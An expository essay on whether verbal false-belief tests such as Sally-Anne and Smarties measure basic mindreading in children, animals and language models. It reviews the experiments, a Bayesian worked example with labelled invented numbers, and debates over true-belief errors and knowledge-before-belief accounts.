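# Verbal false-belief tests as measures of mindreading in infants, animals and machines

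## The Sally-Anne test and the claim about it

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test, a short puppet story followed by a question, to find out whether a child understands that another person can believe something false. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble was moved. Most children younger than about four answer "the box", and for a long time many psychologists took that mistake as a sign that young children cannot attribute beliefs to anyone.

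In other tests, too, a researcher tells or shows a child a story about someone who is mistaken, and the child answers a question about that person by speaking or pointing. Critics claim that these verbal false-belief tests are a poor measure of the basic understanding of minds that a baby or an ape might have. The dispute now extends to language models, because researchers give them the same stories. The reason the story includes a mistaken character goes back to a chimpanzee named Sarah, and knowing that reason helps in judging the critics' claim.

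### Why the character has to be wrong

The primate researchers Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". In their sense, an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can see mental states directly, and because someone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour. Many researchers now prefer the word "mindreading", which means the same thing. The mental states Premack and Woodruff listed included purpose, which they thought people attribute most often, as well as knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending.

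Sarah was fourteen and had learned a simplified visual language years earlier. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung too high, lay beyond the bars or were behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave her two photographs and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. One photograph showed the man solving his problem, for instance by stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem in which the man had to clear heavy cement blocks from a box. In later tests she matched a key to a man stuck in a cage, and a burning wick to someone shivering beside a dead heater.

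Premack and Woodruff explained this by proposing that Sarah thought the man wanted the bananas and that he knew how to reach them. They admitted that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would do in his place. One follow-up counted against the second possibility. When the man on the tape was her favourite trainer, Sarah chose photographs of success all eight times. When he was a man she did not care for, she chose success only two times out of eight, and otherwise picked failures such as the man falling over the box.

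Three philosophers, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, replied in the same journal, and all three saw a gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes it, an animal that sees a situation the same way as the one it is watching can predict the other's behaviour from its own knowledge, without thinking about the other's mind. The psychologists Bloom and German give an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000). If A knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees B looking for food, A may expect B to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. The prediction is right whether or not A has considered what B believes.

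The remedy is to give B a false belief. Someone moves the chocolate to the box while B is away, so B still thinks it is in the basket. A person who predicts from where the chocolate actually is will now say "box", while one who predicts from B's belief will say "basket". Knowledge and perception are less useful for this purpose because nobody can know or see what is not the case. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, proposed a version for chimpanzees. The animals watch an experimenter use a key to open a locker full of bananas and then leave the key in Box A. While he is away, a second person, "Sneaky Pete", moves the key to Box B. Chimpanzees that attribute beliefs should expect the experimenter to go to Box A when he returns, even though they know the key is in Box B.

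The false-belief requirement is a standard of proof. It identifies cases in which a correct prediction is hard to explain without mindreading, but does not establish how much mindreading goes on in ordinary life, where people's beliefs are mostly true. It also left the practical problem of how a chimpanzee could show what it expected. This problem did not arise with children, because an experimenter could ask them what they expected.

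Researchers could have tested for an understanding of false beliefs without asking questions. NeuroDiving's podcast episode *An Intellectualist Fossil* traces Dennett's idea to the Punch and Judy puppet show, where small children squeal, without being asked anything, as Punch prepares to get rid of a box that he wrongly thinks has Judy in it. But researchers took up the question-and-answer version first, and few followed Dennett's hint about spontaneous reactions until much later.

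### Three versions of the test

The psychologists Wimmer and Perner (1983) published the first version for children, under the same title as Dennett's reply, *Beliefs about Beliefs*. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a green one. The child then has to point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. Wimmer and Perner told each child two such stories. None of the three-to-four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds.

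Two further results make it hard to attribute these scores to forgetting or luck. When four-to-six-year-olds answered incorrectly, they had forgotten the first location in only about a fifth of cases. Wimmer and Perner also continued the story so that the boy wanted either to tell a friend where the chocolate was or to mislead a rival. Because the boy believed the chocolate was in the blue cupboard, he would send a friend there and a rival to the green cupboard, where it actually was. Children who had correctly predicted where the boy would search also correctly predicted where he would send the other person 85% of the time.

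Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, pared the story down so that autistic children could follow it. The result is the Sally-Anne test proper:

1. The experimenter introduces the two dolls and checks that the child knows which is which.
2. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves.
3. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box.
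4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the belief question: "Where will Sally look for her marble?"
5. Two control questions follow. The reality question is where the marble really is, and the memory question is where it was in the beginning.

The experimenter then repeats the story, this time moving the marble to his own pocket. A child passes by answering the belief question correctly both times. The control questions identify children who have lost track of the story, but not those who followed it and misunderstood the belief question, or who cannot help naming the place where the marble is.

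Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested 27 typically developing preschoolers with an average age of about four and a half, 14 older children with Down's syndrome and 20 older autistic children. All of them answered the control questions correctly. Twenty-three of the preschoolers and 12 of the children with Down's syndrome passed the belief question, but only 4 of the autistic children did. The other 16 autistic children all pointed to where the marble really was. General intellectual disability could hardly explain their failure, because the autistic group had a higher average mental age than the group with Down's syndrome on both verbal and nonverbal measures. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs.

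Some psychologists also took the result as evidence that the test measures social understanding, since people who have trouble in social life fail it. Bloom and German object that typical three-year-olds fail as well, yet they talk, pretend and deal with other people far more easily than the autistic children who give the same wrong answer. The lack of any theory of mind can hardly be what the two groups have in common. The sample was also small, and four autistic children passed, so the result did not show that autism rules out an understanding of false belief.

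The third version uses no dolls. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) introduced it in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*. It is now called the unexpected-contents test, or the Smarties test, after the British sweets. Barreau and Morton (1999) describe the routine in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*. An experimenter shows the child a Smarties tube and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube, shows that it holds pencils, closes it again and asks, "When I first showed you this tube what did you think was in here?" About 70% of three-year-olds say "Pencils". In some studies, they do no better when asked what they *said* was in the tube, though they said it less than ten seconds earlier. In a variant, the experimenter asks what another person, who has not looked inside, will think the tube contains.

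In the basic Smarties test, the false belief is one the child held a moment earlier, so a failure cannot come from losing track of a story about two dolls. It may still come from the wording of the question or from the child's memory, as Barreau and Morton suspect.

### Terms

A false belief is one that does not match how things are, such as Sally's belief that the marble is still in her basket. Many theorists hold that to attribute a false belief, a child needs metarepresentation, which means representing a representation as such. For example, a photograph of a dog is a representation, and the thought that the photograph shows the dog, and may show it wrongly, represents that representation. Theorists differ on how much metarepresentation requires. Rakoczy, in *The Development of Implicit Theory of Mind*, counts any ascription of beliefs and desires as metarepresentation, since these are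 ways people represent the world. Josef Perner, who co-wrote the Maxi and Smarties studies, also requires the child to understand that beliefs can misrepresent the world.

An auxiliary demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, an arithmetic test in French also requires knowing French. In the Sally-Anne test, possible auxiliary demands include understanding the question and a good deal of executive function, the control processes that hold information in mind, suppress a strong response and switch between rules. The child has to keep the object's original and current locations in mind and resist answering with the current one.

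"Core mindreading" is not a standard technical term, but similar terms exist. Alan Leslie, one of the designers of the Sally-Anne test, has written with colleagues about "core mechanisms" in theory of mind. On Leslie's (2005) account, a specialised brain system matures during the first two years of life and gives children their first concepts of mental states, which they can then use to learn. He compares this to infants' grasp of solid objects. Babies look longer when one solid thing seems to pass through another, yet toddlers reaching for a hidden toy search as if that could happen. The comparison links his view to the core-knowledge theories defended by developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke, which hold that humans start life with a few systems for dealing with objects, numbers and agents, and share much of them with other animals.

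Both views include claims about innateness and specialisation that many researchers reject. Here, core mindreading means only whatever basic ability to track others' mental states exists without language, early in human life or in other species. Whether this ability extends to beliefs, and how it works, are open questions.

### The argument and its opponents

With these terms the claim becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

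1. Verbal false-belief tests demand abilities besides mindreading.
2. Infants and animals lack those abilities, or have too little of them.
3. Mindreading includes more than attributing false beliefs.
4. Tests without those demands give a different picture of what infants and animals can do.
5. Therefore the score on a verbal false-belief test is a poor guide to core mindreading.

If the first two premises are true, failing the test is uninformative, because a baby who cannot follow the question would fail whatever it understood about minds. These premises give no reason to think that the baby understands anything about minds, so the argument also needs the fourth. The third premise supports the conclusion separately. A creature might track goals and knowledge without any grasp of false belief, and even a false-belief test with no auxiliary demands would miss that ability. Bloom and German's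 two reasons for abandoning the test are in effect the first and third premises. They wrote before anyone had reported that infants respond to false beliefs.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise outright, but researchers disagree about whether the extra demands make three-year-olds fail. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer argued that a limit in the child's concepts explains the failure better than three alternatives, which are that children forget the facts, do not understand the expectations behind the mistake, or misread the question. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, calls those who take this side empiricists, because they think children acquire the concept of belief at around four. Nativists like Leslie think children have the concept earlier and that the demands of the task hide it. Most nativists attribute the failure to executive function, but Westra, who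 also accepts early belief concepts, thinks the main problem is that young children do not expect a question to be about beliefs.

The second premise is safe with regard to language, at least for infants. It is less clear for animals, because Sarah had some symbols and species may well differ in self-control. A defender of the premise therefore has to argue for it separately for each ability and each species.

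Opposition to the third premise is partly about what counts as "mindreading". Rakoczy treats ascribing attitudes like belief and desire as central to theory of mind, and someone who agrees can accept that infants follow gaze and anticipate goals without calling this mindreading in the full sense. A more substantial objection, in the spirit of Dennett's criterion, is that mindreading may include more than attributing false beliefs, but only false-belief cases can prove that it is happening.

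Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. Some critics accept that infants and apes behave as reported but deny that the behaviour requires mindreading. Ruffman and Perner (2005), in a reply to Leslie, suggest that infants may use a behaviour rule such as "people look for objects where they last saw them". The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) argues that apes use "submentalizing", general mental processes that happen to yield the right predictions. Others doubt the findings, since several infant experiments have failed to replicate. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, take the middle position that a creature could track beliefs within limits without representing them as beliefs. If they are right, the conclusion still stands, because core mindreading in the thin sense does not require a concept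 of belief.

Finally, a defender of the verbal tests can accept the conclusion but deny that it is a criticism. Wimmer and Perner wanted to know when children can explicitly represent another person's belief as wrong. Their test may measure that well even if it reveals little about babies. In that case, the mistake is to treat the score as a measure of mindreading in general.

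## What a pass or a fail can show

Nobody can observe mindreading directly, so psychologists use the score on a task as a proxy for it. With a good proxy, people who have the ability mostly score high and people who lack it mostly score low. Reading aloud, for example, is a fair measure of reading comprehension for most schoolchildren. But a child who cannot speak will fail even if she reads well, and a child who has learned to sound out letters may pass without understanding the text. A test can therefore produce both false negatives and false positives, and how often it produces each depends on who takes it.

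Psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. A child who can read but cannot speak will fail a reading test that requires speech, because speech is an auxiliary demand, separate from the ability being tested. When a three-year-old says that Sally will look in the box, we cannot tell from her answer whether she has no idea that people can be mistaken, or understands this but cannot meet an auxiliary demand of the test.

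### Bloom and German's two reasons

Bloom and German's first reason for abandoning the false-belief test as a test of theory of mind is that it also demands other abilities. The child has to follow two characters through a story, keep both of the marble's locations in mind, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Control questions show that three-year-olds can manage some of this. Bloom and German think that one- and two-year-olds lack the attention and language for it.

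Results from three-year-olds are harder to interpret. By 2000 many researchers had simplified the test, and three-year-olds often passed the simpler versions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks that children's understanding of the mind changes at about four, took this to show only a "fragile and fragmentary" grasp of false belief. Bloom and German concede that the simplifications lower the age of passing by only about six months to a year. Someone who believes in such a change can accept this and date the change a little earlier.

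Their stronger argument is that no simplification can remove the difficulty. Beliefs are normally true, and any false-belief test requires reasoning about one that is not. Even a child who understands that beliefs can be false has to override a rule of thumb that nearly always works, such as "people do what will get them what they want". Three-year-olds also fail some similarly structured tasks that involve no beliefs, so their failure on Sally-Anne is weak evidence of a problem with beliefs in particular.

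The second reason is that theory of mind involves more than understanding false beliefs. Bloom and German describe an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, sometimes with a parent in the room and sometimes without. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been away. They seemed to take account of what the parent knew, at an age when children usually fail the Sally-Anne test. Bloom and German suggest that psychologists may be obsessed with the test because it is the one measure of theory of mind that children are bad at.

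They still want to keep the test for other purposes, such as comparing how hard children find beliefs, photographs and drawings, or studying older people with impairments. They also say that passing is informative about what a child or an animal understands, while failure "isn't necessarily informative". A pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. This asymmetry seems right for Sally-Anne, but it depends on two quantities that vary between subjects.

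### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change someone's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result given the ability) / P(result given no ability)

The prior odds are the odds that the child has the ability before anyone sees the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio well above 1 is evidence for the ability, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence against it.

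In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a child who understands false belief must also follow the story, understand the question and resist naming the marble's real location. If she fails at any of these, she gives the reality answer, "the box". For a two-year-old who understands false belief, the chances of success at the three tasks are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If the chances are independent, she passes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28% of the time. For a five-year-old with the same understanding, the chances are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.9, so she passes about 84% of the time. A child of either age who lacks the understanding fails 90% of the time.

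| Invented example | Two-year-old | Five-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Fails although she has the ability | 72% | 16% |
| Fails without the ability | 90% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Someone who initially gives each child a 50% chance of understanding false belief should lower that estimate only slightly, to 44%, if the two-year-old fails, but to 15% if the five-year-old fails. A pass should raise the estimate to 74% for the two-year-old and 89% for the five-year-old. Bloom and German's asymmetry therefore holds for the two-year-old, but both results are informative for the five-year-old.

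Repeating the test with a two-year-old who fails it adds little evidence about whether she understands false beliefs. If she failed because she misunderstood the question, she will probably misunderstand it again.

A pass is informative only because children without the ability rarely pass. Suppose that five-year-olds who don't understand false belief have a shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The ratio for a pass then falls from 8.4 to about 1.05, so a pass is almost no evidence that a child understands false belief. A language model may have a shortcut that no child has, because its training text may include the test stories.

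Group scores are ambiguous in a similar way. If all the two-year-olds in a group understand false belief and face the demands above, 28% will pass. But 28% will also pass if only a fifth of them understand it, the demands never cause those children to fail, and the rest pass 10% of the time. A pass rate can therefore show how many children understand false belief only if we know how often the demands cause children who understand it to fail.

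### The age curve

The largest body of evidence on pass rates comes from Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. They pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions (roughly, a condition is one age group taking one version of the test). Their main analysis used 362 conditions about another person's belief, from studies in which children answered control questions almost perfectly. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, more than 80% of answers were wrong. At 44 months, children were as likely to be right as wrong. The odds of a correct answer multiplied by 2.94 with each year of age, so at 56 months about 75% of answers were correct.

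Nearly all the conditions offered two possible answers, so children who guessed would be right about half the time. Up to about 41 months, children did significantly worse than that, which shows that they were not merely guessing. The object's real location drew them towards the wrong answer. They may have thought that people always look where things are, or they may have known better and been unable to resist naming the real location. Below-chance scores fit both explanations.

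Four changes to the test helped. Where children of 44 months would otherwise get 50% right, they got roughly two-thirds right when:

- someone moved the object expressly to trick the character;
- the child took an active part in the switch;
- the object was no longer there at all, for instance because someone had eaten the chocolate;
- the experimenter stated or pictured what the character believed.

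Children did equally well whether the test used dolls or real people, whether it involved a moved object or a misleading container, and whether it asked where the character would look or what he would think. They were no better at reporting their own earlier false beliefs than at predicting someone else's. Scores improved with age in the same way across countries, but differed at any given age. At the age when American children got half the answers right, Australian children got 69% and Japanese children 40%.

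Wellman and colleagues interpreted this as a genuine conceptual change between two and a half and five. They argued that if young children had the concept and the test merely kept them from showing it, easier versions should help the youngest most and lift them above chance. Instead, the four changes helped younger and older children about equally, and even a statistical model that combined deception, an absent object and a stated belief predicted above-chance scores only from 40 months. In one study, children with an average age of 39 months took a version with three of the four helpful features and answered 14 of 38 questions correctly. Since so many details of the test made no difference, Wellman and colleagues thought the scores probably depended on the one thing that stayed the same across versions, the children's conception of belief.

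In *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, Scholl and Leslie (2001) accepted the meta-analysis's data but argued that they add no support for conceptual change, though they are consistent with it. They denied that a theory of early competence such as Leslie's requires easier tests to help only younger children, or to help them more than older ones.

The invented example supports them on this point. Suppose both children in it understand false belief, and an experimenter removes the third demand, the pull of the marble's real location. The two-year-old's chance of passing rises from 28% to 56%, and the five-year-old's from 84% to 93%. Wellman and colleagues measured odds, which rise by a factor of 3.3 for the two-year-old and 2.6 for the five-year-old. The benefit is fairly similar at the two ages, and the two-year-old ends up near chance, much as the youngest children did in the real data. Other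 numbers would give other patterns, so the example shows only that early understanding could produce such results.

In a rejoinder, *Theory of mind and conceptual change*, Wellman and Cross conceded that their findings did not definitively rule out early competence, but they thought the existing early-competence theories, including Leslie's, had become less likely. By their account, Leslie's theory predicted that reducing the need for self-control would help older children more than younger children, and that children would develop on a consistent timetable. Both predictions conflicted with the data.

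The meta-analysis is good evidence that the failures do not come from quirks of particular stories, puppets or wordings. It is much weaker evidence that they do not come from a demand every version shares. Bloom and German had identified one such demand, the need to set aside the usual assumption that beliefs are true. When children took two similar tests in a row, they gave the same kind of answer 84% of the time. This suggests that the test measures something fairly stable, but that could be a concept or a persistent difficulty with the test.

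### Passing for the wrong reason

The two highest results in the meta-analysis, by a wide margin, came from a study by Sheffield and colleagues, in which children of 30 and 36 months answered correctly more than 85% of the time. The children first saw that a red box and a green box were both empty. Cookie Monster then came in and said he thought his cookie was in the red box. The experimenter asked where Cookie Monster thought his cookie was, so a child could pass by repeating what Cookie Monster had just said.

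Wellman and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which children knew that a hidden cup was blue. A woman called Ellie, who could not see the cup, said she thought it was white. When asked what Ellie thought, three-year-olds systematically said "blue". A question like this reverses Bloom and German's asymmetry. Passing shows little, because a child can pass by repeating what Ellie said, but failing is surprising and may well mean that the child has trouble with the idea of false belief.

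A critic can discard these tests as unusual, but one of the standard test's own controls raises a more serious doubt about it. In the true-belief version of the Maxi story, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so he knows where it is. Researchers introduced this version to check that three-year-olds who fail the false-belief test can follow such a story, and three-year-olds generally pass it. But older children who had begun to pass the false-belief test began to fail the true-belief one. They said Maxi would go to the cupboard he had seen his mother take the chocolate from. *The knowledge ("true belief") error in 4- to 6-year-old children* (Huemer, Schröder and colleagues, 2022) investigated the same error in 95 Austrian children. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reports that studies from several laboratories agree on the pattern,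 and that children recover only at about eight to ten.

The psychologist William Fabricius thinks that these children do not understand beliefs at all. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, set out the two rules that he believes they use instead, which he calls perceptual access reasoning:

1. Someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who does not see it does not know.
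2. Someone who knows gets it right, and someone who does not know gets it wrong.

In the ordinary false-belief story, Maxi comes back and cannot see the chocolate. The child concludes by the first rule that he doesn't know where it is, and by the second that he will go to the wrong place. The only wrong place is where Maxi believes the chocolate is, so the child passes without thinking about beliefs. In the true-belief story, Maxi watches the move, leaves and returns. He again cannot see the chocolate, so the child predicts that he will go to the wrong place, and she fails. On this theory, she disregards what Maxi saw earlier because she has no notion of a belief that lasts after the situation has changed.

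| How the child reasons | False-belief test | True-belief test |
|---|---|---|
| Maxi will look where the chocolate is | Fail | Pass |
| Maxi can't see it, so he will be wrong | Pass | Fail |
| Maxi will look where he believes it is | Pass | Pass |

One of Fabricius's two tests of the theory added a third, irrelevant answer to the false-belief test. A child who expects only that the character will be wrong has no reason to choose the place where he believes the object is over the irrelevant one. In three studies with over 150 five- and six-year-olds, Fabricius and Khalil found that many passed the usual version but chose the irrelevant answer in the new one. Perner and Horn used a simpler three-answer test and took their results to refute the theory. The two sides still disagreed about that experiment when Hedger and Fabricius wrote.

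His other method was to give the same child a false-belief and a true-belief test. In one true-belief test, the child found a pencil in an M&M's bag, then watched the experimenter replace it with M&M's. The child was then asked what Elmo, who had not looked inside, would think was in the bag. A child who uses the two rules should say "a pencil". Across three studies with 108 children, Fabricius and colleagues classed 29% of four-and-a-half-year-olds and 64% of six-and-a-half-year-olds as reasoning about beliefs. Hedger and Fabricius estimate that about 35% of children understand belief when they turn five, though about 75% pass the ordinary test. If both figures are right, fewer than half of the passes at that age reflect an understanding of belief. Critics of the test had attributed children's failures to task factors, and *Perceptual Access Reasoning*, a 2021 commentary from Monograph Matters,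 points out that Fabricius uses such factors to explain their successes.

Other psychologists think the true-belief question itself misleads the children. Everyone who followed the story, including the experimenter, already knows the answer. People rarely ask what someone thinks, or where he will go, unless he might be mistaken. A four-year-old who has begun to notice this may suspect that she has missed something and guess that Maxi is wrong. A three-year-old takes the question literally and answers correctly.

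Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues tested this with road signs in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks ...* (2022). They showed 88 children aged three to six animated stories in which the colour of a sign at a crossing indicated where a vehicle was. When the vehicle moved, the sign changed with it in the true-sign story but stayed the same in the false-sign story. The question about the true sign was as trivial as the one about Maxi's true belief, but not about anyone's mind. Ninety-three per cent of the children answered it correctly, with no evidence of the decline that appeared in the true-belief test. Children who passed the false-belief test also tended to pass the false-sign test (a correlation of 0.46), which suggests that they had grasped something general about misrepresentation.

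The pragmatic explanation predicts the result for true signs, but that result does not refute Fabricius, whose rules are about what people see and know. Schidelko and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their true-belief results are not strictly incompatible with his view. They put more weight on earlier experiments in which children had no trouble with a true-belief test without a question, or with one that the experimenter introduced as "a baby question". *The ‘True Belief Error’ in 4- to 6-Year-Old Children*, a conference abstract by Huemer, Gruber and colleagues (2019), reports that the error disappears when the experimenter ensures that the character has the relevant knowledge. But just asking children whether the character had seen the move made no reliable difference in the 2022 study.

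Schidelko and Rakoczy then tested the two explanations with 165 children aged four to seven. In the standard true-belief story, children who had passed a false-belief test were right only 20% of the time. They did better than chance when the experimenters removed the features that should trigger Fabricius's rules, for example by having the character stay after the move. They also did so when the experimenters kept those features but added a second character who had missed the move. This addition gave the question a purpose, because someone was now mistaken. A child using only the two rules should have expected both characters to go wrong, since neither could see the object on returning, but children tended to answer correctly for both.

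Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had produced this result. In his reanalysis, the seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.90 on the true-belief question in the two-character story, and the four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.55, no different from chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) objected in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* that he had included children who failed the initial false-belief test, and that there were many more of these children among the youngest. When they left those children out, every age group got at least 75% right.

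The correction is fair, because the puzzle concerns children who pass. But each condition began with only about ten children of each age, and Rakoczy and Schidelko describe their analysis of this condition as exploratory. The evidence still favours the view that many four-year-olds who pass understand false belief. Rakoczy and Schidelko allow that children of this age may have the concept and still sometimes use the shortcut. In that case, a single pass would not show which a child had used, and a true-belief question could help only if its oddness did not confuse her.

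## Goals, knowledge, ignorance and belief: what mindreading includes

A child who passes the Sally-Anne test for the right reason has shown only that she can track one kind of mental state, belief. Tracking what someone wants, sees or knows leads to different predictions from tracking what that person believes, so an experimenter can in principle tell these abilities apart without asking questions.

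### What each kind of observer would predict

Imagine an observer that cannot talk, watching Sally, her marble, a basket, a box and a bag.

A goal is the outcome an action is directed towards. Suppose Sally keeps reaching for the marble and ignores a button next to it, and then someone swaps the two. An observer that tracks her goal will expect her to reach for the marble in its new place, while one that has learned only where her hand goes will expect her to reach for the same spot as before. The psychologist Amanda Woodward introduced a test of this kind for infants in 1998.

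To track line of sight, the observer has to work out whether anything stands between Sally and the marble. If Anne puts up a screen that hides the marble from Sally but not from the observer, an observer that tracks only goals will still expect Sally to reach for the marble, but one that also tracks line of sight will not.

An agent can still know where an object is after it goes out of sight. Suppose Sally watches Anne drop the marble into the box and close the lid. Nobody can see the marble now, so an observer that tracks only Sally's current line of sight cannot predict where she will search for it. An observer that tracks her knowledge expects her to open the box, because she saw the marble go in.

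It is harder to tell whether an observer attributes ignorance. If Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, the observer may stop predicting what Sally will do without representing her as ignorant. An observer that does represent her as ignorant might expect her to hesitate or search, or might show her where the marble is. It might also assume, like the children in Fabricius's theory, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

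An observer that attributes a false belief to Sally expects her to look in the basket, where she left the marble. An observer that merely expects her to make a mistake has no reason to expect the basket rather than the bag.

| What the observer tracks besides Sally's goal | She watched the marble go into the box | Anne moved it from the basket to the box while she was away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Box | Box |
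| Current line of sight | No prediction | No prediction |
| Knowledge | Box | No prediction |
| Ignorance, with the rule that ignorant people go wrong | Box | Basket or bag |
| Belief | Box | Basket |

### Telling a parent what she missed

The best-known evidence that two-year-olds track other people's ignorance is Daniela O'Neill's 1996 study, which Bloom and German use as their example of early mindreading. Besides the task with the toy on the high shelf, O'Neill used a simpler hiding game, which Moll and Tomasello (2007) describe. An experimenter put something the child wanted into one of two opaque containers, both out of reach, and the child had to ask a parent to get it. The parent had either watched the hiding, or had left the room or closed her eyes. Children between two and two and a half gestured more, and more specifically, when the parent had not seen where the object was hidden.

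The parent in this game has no false belief, since she has no view about which container to open. The child also does more than refrain from making predictions, because the extra pointing gives the parent information she lacks. But a child could do this by following a looser rule, such as "tell people about things that happened while they weren't taking part", without connecting seeing with knowing.

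Other experiments lend some support to that worry. In *Social Engagement Leads 2-Year-Olds to Overestimate Others’ Knowledge* (Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2011), two-year-olds shared two objects with an adult and then played with a third that the adult could not see. If the adult stayed nearby or kept talking to them, the children tended to treat her as though she knew the third object too. They seem to have relied more on their contact with her than on what she could see.

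Still, the ability starts early and isn't tied to vision. In experiments that Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) review, an adult reacted excitedly towards an object. One-year-olds took her to be excited about that object if it was new to her, but looked around the room for something else if she already knew it. By 24 months, Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) found, children's understanding of what others know extends beyond what those people have seen. The evidence for early sensitivity to knowledge and ignorance has also replicated more consistently than the evidence for early sensitivity to false belief, according to Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people’s experiences of objects?*

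### Knowledge before belief

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as true belief that meets some further condition, such as being justified. If the concept of knowledge is built that way, nobody can have it without the concept of belief. In *Knowledge First*, Antilici traces an argument against this analysis to a footnote by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson pointed out that, if the analysis were right, children should acquire the concept of belief before the concept of knowledge, but they seem to do the opposite.

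Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge before belief*, make the fullest case that knowledge is the more basic idea. They draw on five kinds of evidence:

- Nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief.
- Children represent knowledge earlier than belief.
- Some patients who have trouble representing beliefs may still be able to represent knowledge.
- Adults probably attribute knowledge automatically, but not belief.
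- When someone asks adults directly, they judge what a person knows faster than what she believes.

Phillips and colleagues argue that these creatures track knowledge rather than something simpler, such as whether Sally has looked in the box, because they find four features across the evidence that they think mark out knowledge. First, Sally can come to know where the marble is by hearing it rattle as well as by seeing it. Second, she can only know what is true, so if the marble is in the box, she can't know that it is in the basket. Third, a lucky guess isn't knowledge, even when it is right. Fourth, the observer can recognise that Sally knows something the observer doesn't, for instance when she peeks into the box and the observer cannot.

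The last feature fits their view that the ability is for learning from others. An animal or a child that can tell who knows where the food is can learn from that individual. Tracking false beliefs would help little with this.

The argument has met several objections. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, calls the arguments coherent and sound but says they do not directly address many cases in which belief appears to develop before knowledge. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, notes that anyone who knows something also has a true belief about it, so it is hard to say which of the two an observer sees as driving an action. If Sally goes to the box because she saw the marble go in, her knowledge and her true belief both explain what she does. Nagel accepts that substantial evidence supports distinguishing knowledge from merely being right,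 and proposes a simpler account of knowledge.

The proposed function is also in tension with the idea that monkeys attribute knowledge as people do, because a shared ability alone cannot explain why only people pass on culture the way they do. Attributing beliefs may make the difference. Phillips and colleagues could answer that people use the shared ability in new ways, but they would then have to explain what makes those uses possible.

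The order in which children succeed is not enough to establish the philosophical conclusion. The conclusion also requires that a two-year-old attributes knowledge in the adult sense to her parent, rather than a precursor that she later replaces. This distinction matters less for judging false-belief tests, since the Sally-Anne test would miss either ability.

### Awareness relations

Alia Martin and Laurie Santos, who also worked on *Knowledge before belief*, had earlier given a more modest account of what primates do, in which a monkey forms "awareness relations" that link another individual to the parts of reality that individual is aware of. When Sally sees the marble go into the basket, the monkey links her to the fact that the marble is there, and expects her to look there. When Anne moves the marble without Sally seeing, the link breaks and nothing replaces it, so the monkey has no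 expectation about where Sally will look. It does not represent her as wrong, or arguably even as ignorant.

This would explain why, as Martin and Santos read the evidence, primates are good at tracking what others see and have seen but fail when they need to represent a belief. It also leads to an unusual prediction. Suppose Anne takes the marble out of the basket while Sally is away, then puts it back. Sally will still look in the basket, where the marble is. But because the marble moved without her seeing it, an observer that relies on awareness relations should no longer have any expectation about where she will look. Researchers have since tested this prediction with monkeys.

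Awareness relations also seem narrower than knowledge as Phillips and colleagues describe it. An observer that doesn't know where the marble is has no fact to link Sally to, so it is unclear how the observer could recognise that she knows more than it does.

### Two systems and registration

Many experimenters have reported that infants' gaze suggests they expect a mistaken person to act on her mistake. Yet three-year-olds answer "the box" when asked where she will look for the object. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for mindreading. One is fast, largely automatic and present in infants, and uses a minimal model of the mind. The other, which verbal tests call on, is slow, develops later with the help of language and executive function, and represents beliefs as such.

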